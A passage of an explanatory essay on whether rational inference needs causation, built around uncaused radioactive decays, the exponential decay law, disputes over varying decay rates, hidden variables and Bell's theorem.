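# Whether rationality requires causation: uncaused events in quantum physics and the limits of causal reasoning

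## Causes, laws and chance: what the question asks

Causation is the relation between an event and whatever brings it about, and the principle of causality is the claim that every event has a cause. Many philosophers and scientists have held that people cannot reason about the world without this principle, whether they are inferring a fire from smoke, forecasting an eclipse, or finding out why a bridge fell. Quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s to describe atoms and their parts, puts the principle in doubt. Physicists can calculate a probability for many atomic events, but in the usual version of the theory no further fact determines whether or when such an event will happen.

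### One atom and one click

Physicists at Yale University can watch such events one at a time. Wang, Penny and colleagues (2026), in *Decay-Resolved Charge Changes from Radioactive Decays in Levitated Microparticles*, implanted atoms of lead-212 just under the surface of a glass sphere three thousandths of a millimetre wide, and held it up in a vacuum with a laser beam. Lead-212 is radioactive. Its unstable nucleus sooner or later turns into the nucleus of another element and throws out a fast particle. The sphere loses charged particles when this happens, so its electric charge jumps. A crystal detector about a centimetre away registers the fast particle if it flies in that direction, as roughly one in six does. The team recorded 2,602 jumps from 14 spheres. A test with non-radioactive spheres showed no jumps in 72 hours.

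The click that accompanies a jump is caused by a particle striking the crystal, and the particle comes from the decay of a nucleus. That decay had many necessary conditions, but there seems to be no condition that fixed when it happened. The instability of the nucleus explains why it decayed at some time or other, but the nucleus was just as unstable an hour earlier, when nothing happened. Somebody also had to put the atom into the sphere, but it had been there ever since without decaying. A jolt from outside at that moment would explain the timing, but physicists know of none and call such decays spontaneous. In *Spontaneity in Nature and its Relation to Randomness and Indeterminism*, Borsboom (2024) traces the history of that word back to Aristotle and Lucretius and takes its core meaning to be "without external stimulus".

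The decay times form a pattern. In an earlier experiment with similar spheres, described in *Mechanical detection of nuclear decays*, Wang, Penny and colleagues (2024) typically saw two to five decays an hour at the start, and the rate then fell. For one sphere, they calculated that the rate halved every 10.3 hours, give or take nearly two hours, which agrees with lead-212's established half-life of 10.6 hours.

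### Laplace's calculator

The French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic denial that anything can happen without a cause in his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*. He held it evident that "a thing cannot occur without a cause which produces it". He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could do the necessary calculations. To it, "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or the past. Laplace's model was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the large planets would disturb it, and put its closest approach to the Sun in early April 1759. Much of Laplace's case depends on his assumption that the same regularity "doubtless" exists in everything else, down to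 the path of one molecule of air.

Laplace conflated the claim that every event has a cause with the claim that the present fixes the future. Philosophers now use "determinism" for the second claim, that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer gives reasons for leaving the word "cause" out of the definition. One is that everyday causes are hardly ever sufficient, meaning that, given the laws of nature, they hardly ever leave only one outcome possible. In his example, the start of a televised football game sends Ted to the fridge for a beer. The game and Ted's thirst are sufficient only if nothing interferes, such as a phone call with tragic news or an asteroid about to hit the house, and nobody could list every possible interference. Sufficient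 conditions must therefore include everything that could affect the outcome. If nothing travels faster than light, then for an event a month from now, they include the state of the whole region within one light-month of where it will happen.

In Laplace's scheme probability comes from human ignorance. Someone who knows that exactly one of three events will occur, and has no reason to favour any of them, gives each a probability of one third. Philosophers call a probability of this sort a credence: a person's degree of belief in a claim, between 0 and 1. A chance, by contrast, is a probability that belongs to the world and does not merely measure someone's ignorance. A coin that has already landed, under somebody's hand, may deserve a credence of one half in heads, though nothing about the coin is open any more. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics a lead-212 nucleus has a chance of one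 half of decaying in the next 10.6 hours, whatever anybody believes about it. Del Santo (2021), in *Indeterminism, causality and information*, adopts a handy test for such a probability, which is that no further investigation could turn up facts that would improve the estimate. (Chance in this sense is not coincidence. Aristotle's man who goes somewhere on other business and happens to collect the money owed to him there has met with luck, but every step of his walk may have had a cause.)

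Laplace wrote that if a person's will acted in one situation but not in another exactly like it, the choice would be "an effect without a cause", and he dismissed the idea as an illusion. Two lead-212 nuclei with the same quantum description appear to fit this pattern when one decays tonight and the other tomorrow.

### Laws and quantum states

A law of nature, as physicists use the term, is a pattern that holds throughout nature. It may be strict, like the conservation of momentum, or assign probabilities, like the rule that every lead-212 nucleus has the same chance of decaying in the next hour, however old it is. Philosophers disagree about what makes a pattern a law.

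The laws of quantum mechanics deal with quantum states. A quantum state is the mathematical description of a system from which physicists calculate the probability of each measurement result. The rule for the calculation is the Born rule. Max Born proposed it in 1926, building, as he told Einstein in a letter that the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein cite, on an idea of Einstein's own. Murthy and Usha Devi (2026), in *Causality, determinism and predictability*, set it out as follows. Write the state as a sum over the possible results, with a number *c*ₙ, the amplitude, attached to each result *n*. The probability of that result is then

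*P*(*n*) = |*c*ₙ|²

Measuring an electron's spin along a line always gives either "up" or "down". If the amplitudes are 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64.

A quantum state left to itself changes deterministically. The Schrödinger equation, the theory's basic law of motion, takes the state at one time to exactly one state at each later time, and small differences between two states do not grow. Laplace's calculator could therefore predict the state of a lead-212 nucleus at any later time. After 10.6 hours, that state would give a probability of one half for "decayed" and one half for "not decayed", and the calculator could not predict the outcome any more precisely from the state alone.

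### Five things that "random" can mean

A person who calls a decay random may have any of five properties in mind. An event is *unpredictable* if nobody could forecast it from the information people can get beforehand. It is *undetermined* if the complete earlier state of the world, with the laws, leaves more than one outcome open. It is *uncaused* if nothing earlier brought it about or helped to. It is *unexplained* if nobody can say why it happened, and *lawless* if it falls under no law, not even a law of probabilities. Any two of these can come apart:

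| Event | It is | It need not be |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on a given day next month, if the weather is chaotic but follows strict laws | unpredictable | undetermined |
| A coin landing heads after a flick of the thumb | unpredictable | uncaused |
| An earthquake that geologists afterwards trace to a slipping fault | unpredictable | unexplained |
| The path of one molecule of air, as Laplace conceived it | unpredictable | lawless |
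| A click after someone moves a radioactive source up to the detector | undetermined | uncaused |
| At least one decay within the hour in a large lump of lead-212 | undetermined | unexplained |
| The decay of one nucleus at seven minutes past three | undetermined | lawless |
| A house fire that burned all the evidence | unexplained | uncaused |
| A ball that starts to slide from rest with nothing pushing it | uncaused | lawless |
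| The first state of a deterministic universe | unexplained | lawless |

The weather is the standard example of the first row. Henri Poincaré studied three bodies moving under one another's gravity and found that two almost identical starting points can lead to very different paths, although each starting point permits only one path. Even without chaos, a small error can ruin a forecast. Del Santo adapts an example of Born's, in which a particle bounces back and forth in a box of length *l*. If its speed is uncertain by Δ*v*, the uncertainty in its position grows as *t*Δ*v*, and by the time *t* = *l*/Δ*v* the particle could be anywhere in the box. For a box one metre long and an error of a millionth of a metre per second, that takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Born also doubted that a speed has an exact value, with infinitely many digits. Del Santo argues that if it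 doesn't, even Newton's physics is not deterministic.

The sliding ball comes from the philosopher John Norton, who described it in 2003. It rests at the top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow it to stay there for ever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, without a push. Some philosophers, including David Malament, question whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system. The universe's first state, in the last row, comes from Hoefer, who writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that under determinism everything later follows from how things stood at the beginning, but there need be no answer to why they stood that way.

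"Uncaused" is the most ambiguous of the five words. Someone who counts only sufficient causes as causes will call every undetermined event uncaused, which eliminates the fifth row of the table. Murthy and Usha Devi take a broader view of causes. They describe a decay as a process governed by definite dynamical laws, whose individual outcome physicists can predict only in terms of probability, and they decline to call it uncaused. They cite the mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann, who argued in the 1930s that the statistical character of quantum mechanics does not by itself overturn the principle of causality.

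### What Heisenberg claimed in 1927

The physicist Werner Heisenberg was blunter. Heisenberg, in *The Physical Content of Quantum Kinematics and Mechanics* (1927), first argued that nobody can know exactly both where an electron is and what its momentum is, momentum being mass times velocity. To locate the electron under a microscope one must bounce light off it. Light of a shorter wavelength gives a sharper position, but it also gives the electron a harder knock. If *q*₁ is the error in position and *p*₁ the disturbance in momentum, then

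*p*₁*q*₁ ~ *h*

where *h* is Planck's constant, a fixed and very small number. Niels Bohr found faults in the microscope argument, which Heisenberg acknowledged in a note added in proof, but the relation itself stood.

Heisenberg stated the law of causality as "When we know the present precisely, we can predict the future". He wrote that the assumption in the first clause is wrong, because nobody can know the present in all detail, even in principle. He concluded that quantum mechanics "establishes the final failure of causality".

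Worded this way, the law is about prediction. It connects what people know with what they can foretell, and the uncertainty relation shows, at most, that some events are unpredictable. If the "when" clause is false, the law can never be used, but it is not refuted. To get from "unpredictable" to "undetermined", Heisenberg needed the further premise that physics should describe only the correlation of observations, and that speculation about a hidden world in which causality still holds is "fruitless and senseless". A reader who rejects that premise can keep determinism, and deterministic versions of quantum mechanics do exist. Heisenberg acknowledged this gap in a letter to Einstein of June 1927, printed in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein. He allowed that God might know the particle's position precisely, so that the law of causality would remain valid but have no effect for human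 beings. He merely found it unattractive to describe more than experiments can reveal. Max von Laue (1934) objected on other grounds in *On Heisenberg's uncertainty relations and their epistemological significance*. In his opinion, the relations show only that concepts taken from Newton's mechanics do not suit atomic processes, which does not settle whether causality holds.

Heisenberg stressed that energy and momentum are conserved as exactly in quantum theory as in earlier physics. He did not claim that atomic events are lawless.

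### From uncaused events to the failure of reason

If reasoning about the world needs causes, and Heisenberg was right that causality fails, something alarming seems to follow. The argument has three steps:

1. Rational inference about the world rests on causes.
2. Some quantum events have no cause.
3. So rational inference fails for those events, or fails altogether.

Leibniz and Kant both gave arguments that bear on step 1, and a cruder version of that step was still circulating in the 1960s. In 1965 Richard Feynman recalled a philosopher's claim that science cannot exist unless "the same conditions always produce the same results", and replied, "Well, they do not" (Today in Science History, *Richard P. Feynman Quotes on Science*).

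The argument is valid only if "cause" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If reasoning requires sufficient causes, step 2 need only be the claim that some events are undetermined. If reasoning requires only earlier conditions that help bring an event about, step 2 must be the much larger claim that a decaying nucleus lacks even those. Step 3 also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, reason fails only for the moment of a decay, and the rest of knowledge is unaffected. The stronger version, in which reason fails altogether, requires the added premise that a single exception undermines the principle everywhere, perhaps because nobody could then tell which other events lack causes.

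"Rational inference" is also ambiguous, and the meaning of step 1 depends on how the term is read. It could mean deduction, or drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. For example, "this atom is lead-212" follows from "every atom in this sample is lead-212" and "this atom is in the sample." On this reading, step 1 would make even the validity of that inference depend on causes in nature. The term could also mean prediction, as when a physicist counts the decays in the first hour and forms an expectation about the tenth. Step 1 would then allow this only where causes connect the later hour to the earlier one.

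On a third reading, step 1 is about explanation. To explain an event would be to name its cause, so if nothing caused the nucleus to decay at seven minutes past three, there would be no explanation of why it decayed then. Step 1 may instead be about choosing what to do. A technician who steps behind a shield before handling a radioactive source believes that the shield will reduce the dose. On this reading, nobody can choose sensibly without such beliefs about the effects of actions.

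## What fixes a radioactive decay and what does not

Lead-212 has a half-life of 10.6 hours, which follows from a single number, its decay constant λ of about 0.065 per hour. The decay constant is the probability per unit time that an unstable nucleus decays, given that it has survived so far.

### A constant chance of decay

Suppose that a sample contains *N* nuclei that have not yet decayed. During a very short time d*t* each of them has a probability λd*t* of decaying, so on average the sample loses λ*N*d*t* nuclei:

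d*N*/d*t* = −λ*N*

Dividing both sides by *N* and adding up the changes from time 0 to time *t* gives ln *N*(*t*) − ln *N*(0) = −λ*t*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Hence

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) exp(−λ*t*)

This is the exponential law. The half-life is the time at which exp(−λ*t*) equals one half, which is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ.

For a single nucleus, exp(−λ*t*) is the probability of surviving for a time *t*. If the nucleus has already survived for a time *s*, its probability of surviving for a further time *t* is

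exp(−λ(*s* + *t*)) / exp(−λ*s*) = exp(−λ*t*)

The age *s* has dropped out. About one lead-212 nucleus in 60,000 lasts a week, and one that does still has an even chance of lasting another 10.6 hours. People and cars are different, because they wear out. Wilczek (2021), in *The Clock Paradox of Quantum Physics*, calls the individual nucleus "a kind of anti-clock", since nobody can observe any difference between an old one and a young one. (Survival is informative to someone who doesn't know what kind of nucleus it is. If it could be either lead-212 or something longer-lived, every hour it lasts favours the second.)

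### Why some nuclei last longer than others

The exponential law takes λ as given. In 1928 George Gamow and, independently, Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon first explained its size for alpha decay, in which a nucleus emits two protons and two neutrons bound together as an alpha particle. The nuclear force holds the alpha particle in at short range, and electrical repulsion drives it away once it is outside. A barrier separates the two regions. Under Newton's laws the particle has too little energy to enter the barrier, so it would stay inside for ever. In quantum mechanics it can escape by tunnelling. Its amplitude shrinks rapidly across the barrier but does not reach zero, so the Born rule gives a small probability of finding the particle outside.

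For a flat-topped barrier of height *V* and width *w*, and a particle of mass *m* and energy *E*, the probability of getting through at one attempt is roughly

*p* ≈ exp(−2*w*√(2*m*(*V* − *E*))/ħ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Multiplying *p* by the number of attempts per second, around 10²¹ in a heavy nucleus, gives an estimate of λ. Because height and width sit inside an exponential, small changes in them have enormous effects. If the barrier stands 10 million electronvolts above the particle's energy and is 15 femtometres wide (a femtometre is a millionth of a millionth of a millimetre), the half-life comes out at less than a thousandth of a second. If it is 25 femtometres wide, the half-life is about 25 years.

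The repulsion weakens with distance, so real barriers slope, and a more energetic alpha particle has a lower and narrower barrier to cross. Thorium-232 emits alpha particles of 4.0 million electronvolts and has a half-life of 14 billion years. Polonium-212 emits alpha particles of 8.8 million electronvolts and has a half-life of about 0.3 millionths of a second. Roughly doubling the energy shortens the half-life by a factor of about 10²⁴.

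So the calculation gives a physical explanation for the rate of decay, but not for the moment when a nucleus decays. It assigns the same barrier, energy and quantum state to every polonium-212 nucleus and yields one value of λ, so nothing in it distinguishes a nucleus that decays almost at once from one that lasts ten half-lives. In the quantum description, the state leaks outwards smoothly. The word "attempts" may suggest instead that one particular knock against the wall succeeds where the others failed, but that image is left over from Newton's physics. Wilczek compares nuclei to hair-trigger bombs in a storm, with quantum fluctuations of space as the wind and an occasional strong gust setting one off. If the gusts were real earlier events, each decay would have a trigger. But the theory does not predict when a gust will occur, and the calculation of λ does not use one.

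### Do the counts look random?

If nuclei decay independently, each with the same constant chance, the number of decays in a fixed period should follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared departure from the mean) equals its mean. A detector that registers an average of 10,000 decays a minute will typically register about 100 more or fewer in any one minute. By the mid-1990s, several experiments had reported variances more than ten times the predicted value over long counting periods, while others had found nothing unusual. One proposed explanation was that decay rates fluctuate slowly, by amounts that longer counting does not average out.

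Concas and Lissia (1996), in *Search for non-Poissonian behavior in nuclear β decay*, looked for this wandering in samarium-151. Like lead-212, it undergoes beta decay, in which a neutron in the nucleus turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino, a very light neutral particle. They placed a source about 15 centimetres from a detector for 76 days, then ran a second experiment for 19 days at about 7 centimetres. Their counting periods ranged from a thousandth of a second to 51,200 seconds (just over 14 hours), with 64 consecutive counts at each length. If the scatter is Poisson, half the average squared difference between neighbouring counts should equal the average count. The ratio of the two was 0.99 ± 0.02, and the agreement held up to the longest periods, where random scatter was a few parts in 100,000 of the count.

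The test had a weakness, which Concas and Lissia analyzed in an appendix. They detected a photon (a particle of light) that accompanies only about three in every 10,000 of the decays. Such random thinning makes almost any sequence look Poisson, even one in which the events bunch together. The variance for the full set of decays could have been tens of times the Poisson value without their noticing, provided the excess was the same at every counting length. Slow fluctuations in the rate would still have been detectable after thinning, so their limit on these applies to all the decays. Their result is therefore strong evidence against such fluctuations but little evidence against bunching. In any case, Poisson counts would not prove that nothing hidden fixes each decay, since a deterministic mechanism can produce the same statistics.

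### The dispute over the Sun

Another challenge to a constant λ came from measurements in which decay rates seemed to vary with the time of year. Jenkins, Fischbach and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Experiments Exhibiting Time-Varying Nuclear Decay Rates*, listed twelve experiments with unexpected variations, most of them yearly, and put the effect at about one part in a thousand. They suspected the Sun, perhaps through its neutrinos, particles that pass through most matter and reach the Earth in slightly greater numbers in January, when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Their case had some support. The twelve experiments used several types of detector, which were unlikely to share a fault. Counts were higher in winter, although the denser winter air should stop more of the emitted electrons. Five of the data sets also showed a roughly monthly cycle, which the seasons could not easily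 explain. In their own measurements of manganese-54, with 19,191 hour-long counts over 877 days, the half-life varied from month to month while the laboratory's temperature, pressure and humidity did not change significantly.

Pommé, Stroh and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants*, tested the idea with more than 60 series of measurements from 14 laboratories, which lasted between 200 days and four decades. They fitted an exponential curve to each series, averaged the deviations from it by time of year, and looked for a yearly variation. In the most stable series, any such variation was below a limit of 0.0006% to 0.008%, depending on the nucleus, whereas Jenkins and colleagues had proposed about 0.1%.

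They also found evidence that the waves came from the instruments. At a Belgian laboratory, eight detectors had measured the same mixed source of americium-241 and europium-152, which decay in different ways. One detector showed yearly waves of 0.167% for americium and 0.161% for europium, while another showed 0.024% and 0.006%. An influence on the nuclei would have produced the same wave in every detector. A radium series from a German laboratory, part of the main evidence for the solar theory, had a wave that was out of step with the Earth's distance from the Sun and that shrank after the laboratory replaced an electrical meter.

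Weather seems to account for much of the rest. Pommé and Pelczar (2022), in *Neutrino-Induced Decay*, report that the counts from a chlorine-36 experiment in Ohio closely followed the outdoor dew point, a measure of humidity. Moisture can get into a laboratory that controls only its temperature, and many detectors miss the slowest electrons, so a slight shift in their electronics changes the count. The point about dense winter air does not conflict with this explanation, because it concerned only what happens between source and detector. The evidence rules out a solar effect of the claimed size, though no measurement could exclude an arbitrarily small one. Even if Jenkins and colleagues had been right, they would have found one more influence on λ, since a rise of a thousandth in a nucleus's chance of decaying in January does not determine when it decays.

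### Changing the rate on purpose

Some influences on λ are large and undisputed. A neutral rhenium-187 atom has a half-life of 41.2 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Removing all its electrons shortens the half-life more than a billionfold. *Half-life determination of heavy ions in a storage ring* (Chen, Leckenby and colleagues, 2025), a review of such measurements, gives the half-life of the bare nucleus as about 32 years. Dysprosium-163 is stable as a neutral atom, but its bare nuclei decay into holmium-163 with a half-life of about seven weeks. Physicists at the GSI laboratory in Darmstadt first observed this decay in 1992.

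In ordinary beta decay, the inner electron shells are full, so the new electron must leave the atom, which takes energy. If those shells are empty, the electron can go directly into one of them, and its binding energy becomes available to the decay. For dysprosium-163 and a few other nuclei, this extra energy allows a decay that would otherwise be impossible.

Leckenby, Sidhu and colleagues (2024), in *High-temperature 205Tl decay clarifies 205Pb dating in early Solar System*, did the experiment with thallium-205, another nucleus that is stable in a neutral atom. They produced bare nuclei by firing a beam of lead at beryllium, then let more than a million of them circulate in a ring-shaped vacuum chamber for up to ten hours. Some decayed into lead-205, which could not at first be told apart from the thallium because it had the same charge and almost the same mass. At the end of each run,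 the team switched on a jet of argon gas that knocked the single electron off each lead ion, which made the lead distinguishable. After 16 runs, they put the half-life of the bare nuclei at 291 days, with an uncertainty of about 10%. An earlier theoretical estimate was 58 days, so physicists may know what a decay rate depends on and still be unable to calculate it well.

Stripping thallium of its electrons causes it to decay, in the everyday sense of "cause", because people can do the stripping, and lead-205 appears when they do and not otherwise. But stripping acts on the whole population of nuclei through the decay constant λ. In a four-hour run, only a few hundred of more than a million nuclei decay, even though all were stripped alike.

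### Very young and very old systems

So far λ has been constant except where something outside the nucleus changed it. Quantum theory implies that this is only an approximation, even for a system that nobody disturbs. The probability that an unstable state has survived until time *t* is |*A*(*t*)|², where

*A*(*t*) = ∫ ρ(*E*) exp(−i*Et*/ħ) d*E*

and ρ(*E*) describes how the state's energy is spread over different values. When *t* is very small, and the spread Δ*E* is finite, this gives

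|*A*(*t*)|² ≈ 1 − (Δ*E*)²*t*²/ħ²

This curve starts out flat, with an initial decay rate of zero, whereas an exponential curve falls immediately, with initial slope −λ. One way to picture the reason for the flat start is that the part of the quantum state describing the decay products has not yet separated from the part describing the intact system, and can still flow back into it.

At very long times, decay departs from the exponential because real systems have a lowest possible energy. A perfectly exponential decay requires a particular bell-shaped ρ(*E*) whose tails extend infinitely in both directions. Cutting off the lower tail leaves a term in *A*(*t*) that shrinks only as a power of *t*. An exponential eventually drops below any such power, so this term comes to dominate. Winter (1961), in *Evolution of a Quasi-Stationary State*, calculated the sequence for a simple barrier. The decay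 rate oscillates irregularly at first and then settles into the exponential stage. A second set of oscillations follows, during which the probability of finding the system undecayed briefly rises several times, before the decay slows to a power law.

In most systems both departures are extremely hard to see. Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Late-Time Decay and Channel Dependence*, give the example of a hydrogen atom in an excited state with an average lifetime of 1.6 billionths of a second. The early departure ends after about a billionth of that lifetime, and the late one begins after 125 lifetimes, when fewer than one atom in 10⁵⁴ would still be excited. The departures are no easier to see in nuclei. Ray, Sikdar and De (2015), in *Signature of non-exponential nuclear decay*, discuss tests on cobalt-60 and potassium-40 that found no early departure, even at tiny fractions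 of the half-lives. The measurements had begun hours after the nuclei formed, far too late to detect one.

Physicists at the University of Texas therefore built an unstable system with a slower start. *Experimental evidence for non-exponential decay in quantum tunnelling* (Wilkinson, Bharucha, Fischer and colleagues, 1997) describes how they held very cold sodium atoms in a row of valleys made of laser light. When they accelerated the row sharply, atoms began to tunnel out and fall behind. According to Physics Today, the decay was flat at first, then faster than its final rate, and became exponential only after 10 to 15 millionths of a second.

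The same laboratory later showed that measuring the atoms changes how fast they escape. In *Observation of the Quantum Zeno and Anti-Zeno effects in an unstable system*, Fischer, Gutiérrez-Medina and Raizen repeatedly reduced the acceleration for long enough to separate the escaped atoms from the trapped ones. This amounts to a measurement and restarts the decay from its slow initial stage. Interrupting after every microsecond of tunnelling slowed the overall escape because the atoms never got past this stage, while interrupting after every five microseconds sped it up because each interval included the faster stage that follows. Nobody can preserve a radioactive nucleus this way. Kofman and Kurizki calculate in *Frequent observations accelerate decay* that measurements frequent enough to halt its decay would destroy it.

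The evidence for the late departure from exponential decay is weaker. In 2006 a team reported that, after a laser pulse, the glow of several dissolved organic compounds faded exponentially for 8 to 20 lifetimes and then more slowly, as a power of time. For nearly two decades nobody confirmed this in another system. Giacosa and colleagues then tested five dyes and found a power-law tail in two of them, erythrosine B and eosin Y, after about ten lifetimes. Others showed no such tail. *Two-exponential decay of Acridine Orange* (2025), for example, describes a dye for which the sum of two exponentials fits the data.

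Dye molecules in a liquid are far from isolated, so the tail could have a more ordinary cause than the quantum effect. In October 2026 the same group examined several candidates in *Late-Time Power Laws in Fluorescence Decays* (Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues, 2026). Models in which the molecules have a range of lifetimes, or pass energy to one another before emitting light, could not reproduce the sharp bend where the exponential gives way to the tail. Delayed light from collisions between pairs of excited molecules was harder to rule out, because it fades as 1/*t*² and can be practically indistinguishable from the quantum effect with a single detector. But the group had used two detectors for different colours. Simple delayed light should fade in the same way at every colour, and for erythrosine B the tail faded as *t* to the power −1.56 in one detector and −2.02 in the other.

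The group concludes that the quantum explanation is better, but allows that more complicated molecular processes could also produce the difference. Its explanation also needs an unusual energy distribution for which it has no established physical cause. Wang, Nazarewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Non-exponential Decay Regime in Open Quantum Systems*, had already pointed out that evidence of late departures from exponential decay in isolated systems was missing, and the dye experiments do not supply it. The late departure therefore remains a firm prediction with suggestive support, unlike the early one, which has been observed.

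Strictly, then, a nucleus's chance of decaying depends slightly on its age, though for lead-212 the effect is far too small to measure. But these corrections only change how the probability varies with time, and the quantum state determines them just as it determines λ.

### What is settled beforehand

Conditions that hold before a decay settle a good deal about it:

- **Whether it can happen.** The energy available decides this, and the energy can depend on the surroundings, as it does for dysprosium-163 with and without its electrons.
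- **What it produces, at least in part.** Samarium-151 always becomes europium-151. In 0.91% of decays, however, the new nucleus starts out with extra energy, and the earlier conditions fix only the probability of that.
- **How probable it is in any given period.** For alpha decay this depends on the barrier and the particle's energy. For beta decay it depends on the energy released, on how closely the nucleus before the decay resembles the one after it, and on which places are free for the new electron.

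They leave open when the decay happens, as far as the quantum state and anything that physicists have measured can show.

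## Whether a hidden cause fixes each quantum outcome

The exponential law of radioactive decay does not show that decays are uncaused. The popular argument that it does is that a nucleus's age makes no difference to its chance of decaying, so nothing inside it can be counting down, and nothing fixes when it decays. *What Can Actually Be Proved About the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Paradox?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose that every nucleus had a fixed lifetime from its creation, and that these lifetimes were distributed as the exponential law requires. Old nuclei would still seem no closer to decay than young ones.

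This is a point about statistics, not a theory of the nucleus. A fixed decay date would not be enough, because stripping the electrons from an atom can change its decay rate. In a version that allows for this, each nucleus has a quota, a number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and decays when its decay constant λ, added up over time, reaches the quota. Doubling λ then halves the time remaining, and the counts again match those of decay by chance. The quota would be a hidden variable, a property that is absent from the quantum state but helps to fix the outcome. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the quota might itself be drawn by chance, in which case the undetermined event has only moved to an earlier time.

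In *A possible experimental test*, Hansson (2018) proposed looking for a hidden mechanism in the gaps between successive decays. The test is modeled on a dripping tap, whose drips look irregular. When physicists plotted each gap between drips against the next ones, the points formed a definite shape, a sign of simple deterministic laws. Hansson's rough trial with americium-241 and a Geiger counter showed no simple shape, though the counter missed most of the decays. A clear shape would be strong evidence for determinism. Hansson thought its absence would count against determinism, but it would not count against quotas, because quotas that are independent of one another would scatter the points just as chance does.

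### Entangled particles and shared instructions

Physicists can test for hidden variables in another way, with entangled particles. Two particles are entangled if they have a joint quantum state that cannot be split into a separate state for each. An example for two electron spins is

(|↑↑⟩ + |↓↓⟩)/√2

where ↑↑ means that both spins are up. Each term has amplitude 1/√2, so by the Born rule the results are "both up" half the time and "both down" half the time. Each result alone is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the two always agree. They also agree if both experimenters turn their instruments sideways.

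Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics is incomplete. When two entangled particles give perfectly correlated results, measuring one lets an observer predict with certainty what the same measurement will give on the other, however far away it is. They reasoned that if the first measurement cannot disturb the distant particle, that particle's result must have been fixed beforehand. The quantum state does not specify that result, so it leaves something out.

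The obvious candidate for a hidden cause is a set of instructions that both particles carry from their common source. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a source that generates two random signs, one for upright measurements and one for sideways measurements, and gives each particle a copy of both. This reproduces every quantum prediction for those two directions, including the lack of correlation when one instrument is upright and the other sideways. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that no such instructions can reproduce the quantum predictions for all directions.

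### Bell's theorem

John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt put Bell's theorem into its most widely used form, known by their initials as CHSH. A source sends one particle of each pair to station A and the other to station B. In every round, each station picks one of two settings, 0 or 1, and records a result of +1 or −1. Let *E*₀₁ be the average product of the two results when A uses setting 0 and B uses setting 1, and likewise for the other combinations. The experimenters calculate

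*S* = *E*₀₀ + *E*₀₁ + *E*₁₀ − *E*₁₁

The theorem's two main assumptions are locality and independence. Locality means that the result at A depends only on A's own setting and on conditions nearby or in the particles' shared past. The setting and result at B make no further difference, and the same holds for the result at B with respect to A. Independence means that the settings are not statistically correlated with the hidden variables.

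Suppose that hidden variables fix every result. Each pair then has four numbers, *A*₀, *A*₁, *B*₀ and *B*₁, which are the results it would give at each station for each setting. All four are +1 or −1. For a single pair,

*A*₀*B*₀ + *A*₀*B*₁ + *A*₁*B*₀ − *A*₁*B*₁ = *A*₀(*B*₀ + *B*₁) + *A*₁(*B*₀ − *B*₁)

If *B*₀ and *B*₁ are equal, the first bracket is +2 or −2 and the second is zero. If they differ, the reverse is true. Either way the total is +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs lies between those values. Nobody can measure all four numbers on one pair, because each station uses one setting per round. But if the settings are independent of the hidden variables, the pairs measured with each combination of settings are a fair sample of all the pairs, so *S* cannot exceed 2.

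Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. For the entangled state above, the average product is the cosine of the angle between the two measurement directions. Suppose A measures at 0° or 90° and B at 45° or −45°. Three of the four combinations are 45° apart, and each has an average product of about 0.707. The fourth, A at 90° with B at −45°, is 135° apart and has an average product of about −0.707. *S* adds the first three and subtracts the fourth, so it equals 2√2, or about 2.83.

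The difference can be shown with a game in which a round counts as a win if the two results agree, except when both settings are 1, in which case they must differ. No list of instructions produces a win for more than three of the four combinations of settings, so a list produces wins at most 75% of the time when the settings are random. The entangled particles produce wins about 85.4% of the time.

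### Why local chance does not help

The proof assumed that hidden variables fix the results completely, but the same limit applies to a local account in which they fix only probabilities and the result at each station is partly random. *A*₀ and the other three numbers then become averages between −1 and +1, and the expression still cannot exceed 2.

In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that, for the CHSH set-up, any local account in which hidden variables act by chance can be replaced by a local account with fixed results. Suppose a particle has a 70% chance of giving +1 at a certain setting. We can instead give it a random number between 0 and 1 at the source, and have it give +1 whenever the number is below 0.7. The statistics are unchanged, but the result is now fixed in advance. Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa write in *Bell's go theorem* (2026) that a shared random recipe yields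 the same correlations as some mixture of definite plans.

Bell's theorem rules out local accounts both with and without chance, so it does not refute determinism. Saying that each result "just happens" does not explain the correlation, because two separate chance events linked only by a shared past would also keep *S* at 2 or below.

Determinism without locality is much harder to exclude. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if each result may depend on both settings, a single random number fixed in advance can reproduce any table of probabilities. The proof covers even an imaginary device with *S* = 4, which quantum mechanics forbids, so such a construction achieves little by itself. It fits a formula to the data but does not supply a law of motion or a physical mechanism.

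### The experiments

Stuart Freedman and John Clauser observed the first violation of a Bell inequality in 1972. According to *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026), they collected pairs of photons from calcium atoms for 200 hours and exceeded the local limit by six standard deviations. Local hidden variables could still explain the result through what physicists call loopholes. The measuring stations might have exchanged signals during a round (the locality loophole), or the detectors might have registered an unrepresentative minority of the pairs (the detection loophole). Later experiments closed one or the other, and from 2015 several closed both at once.

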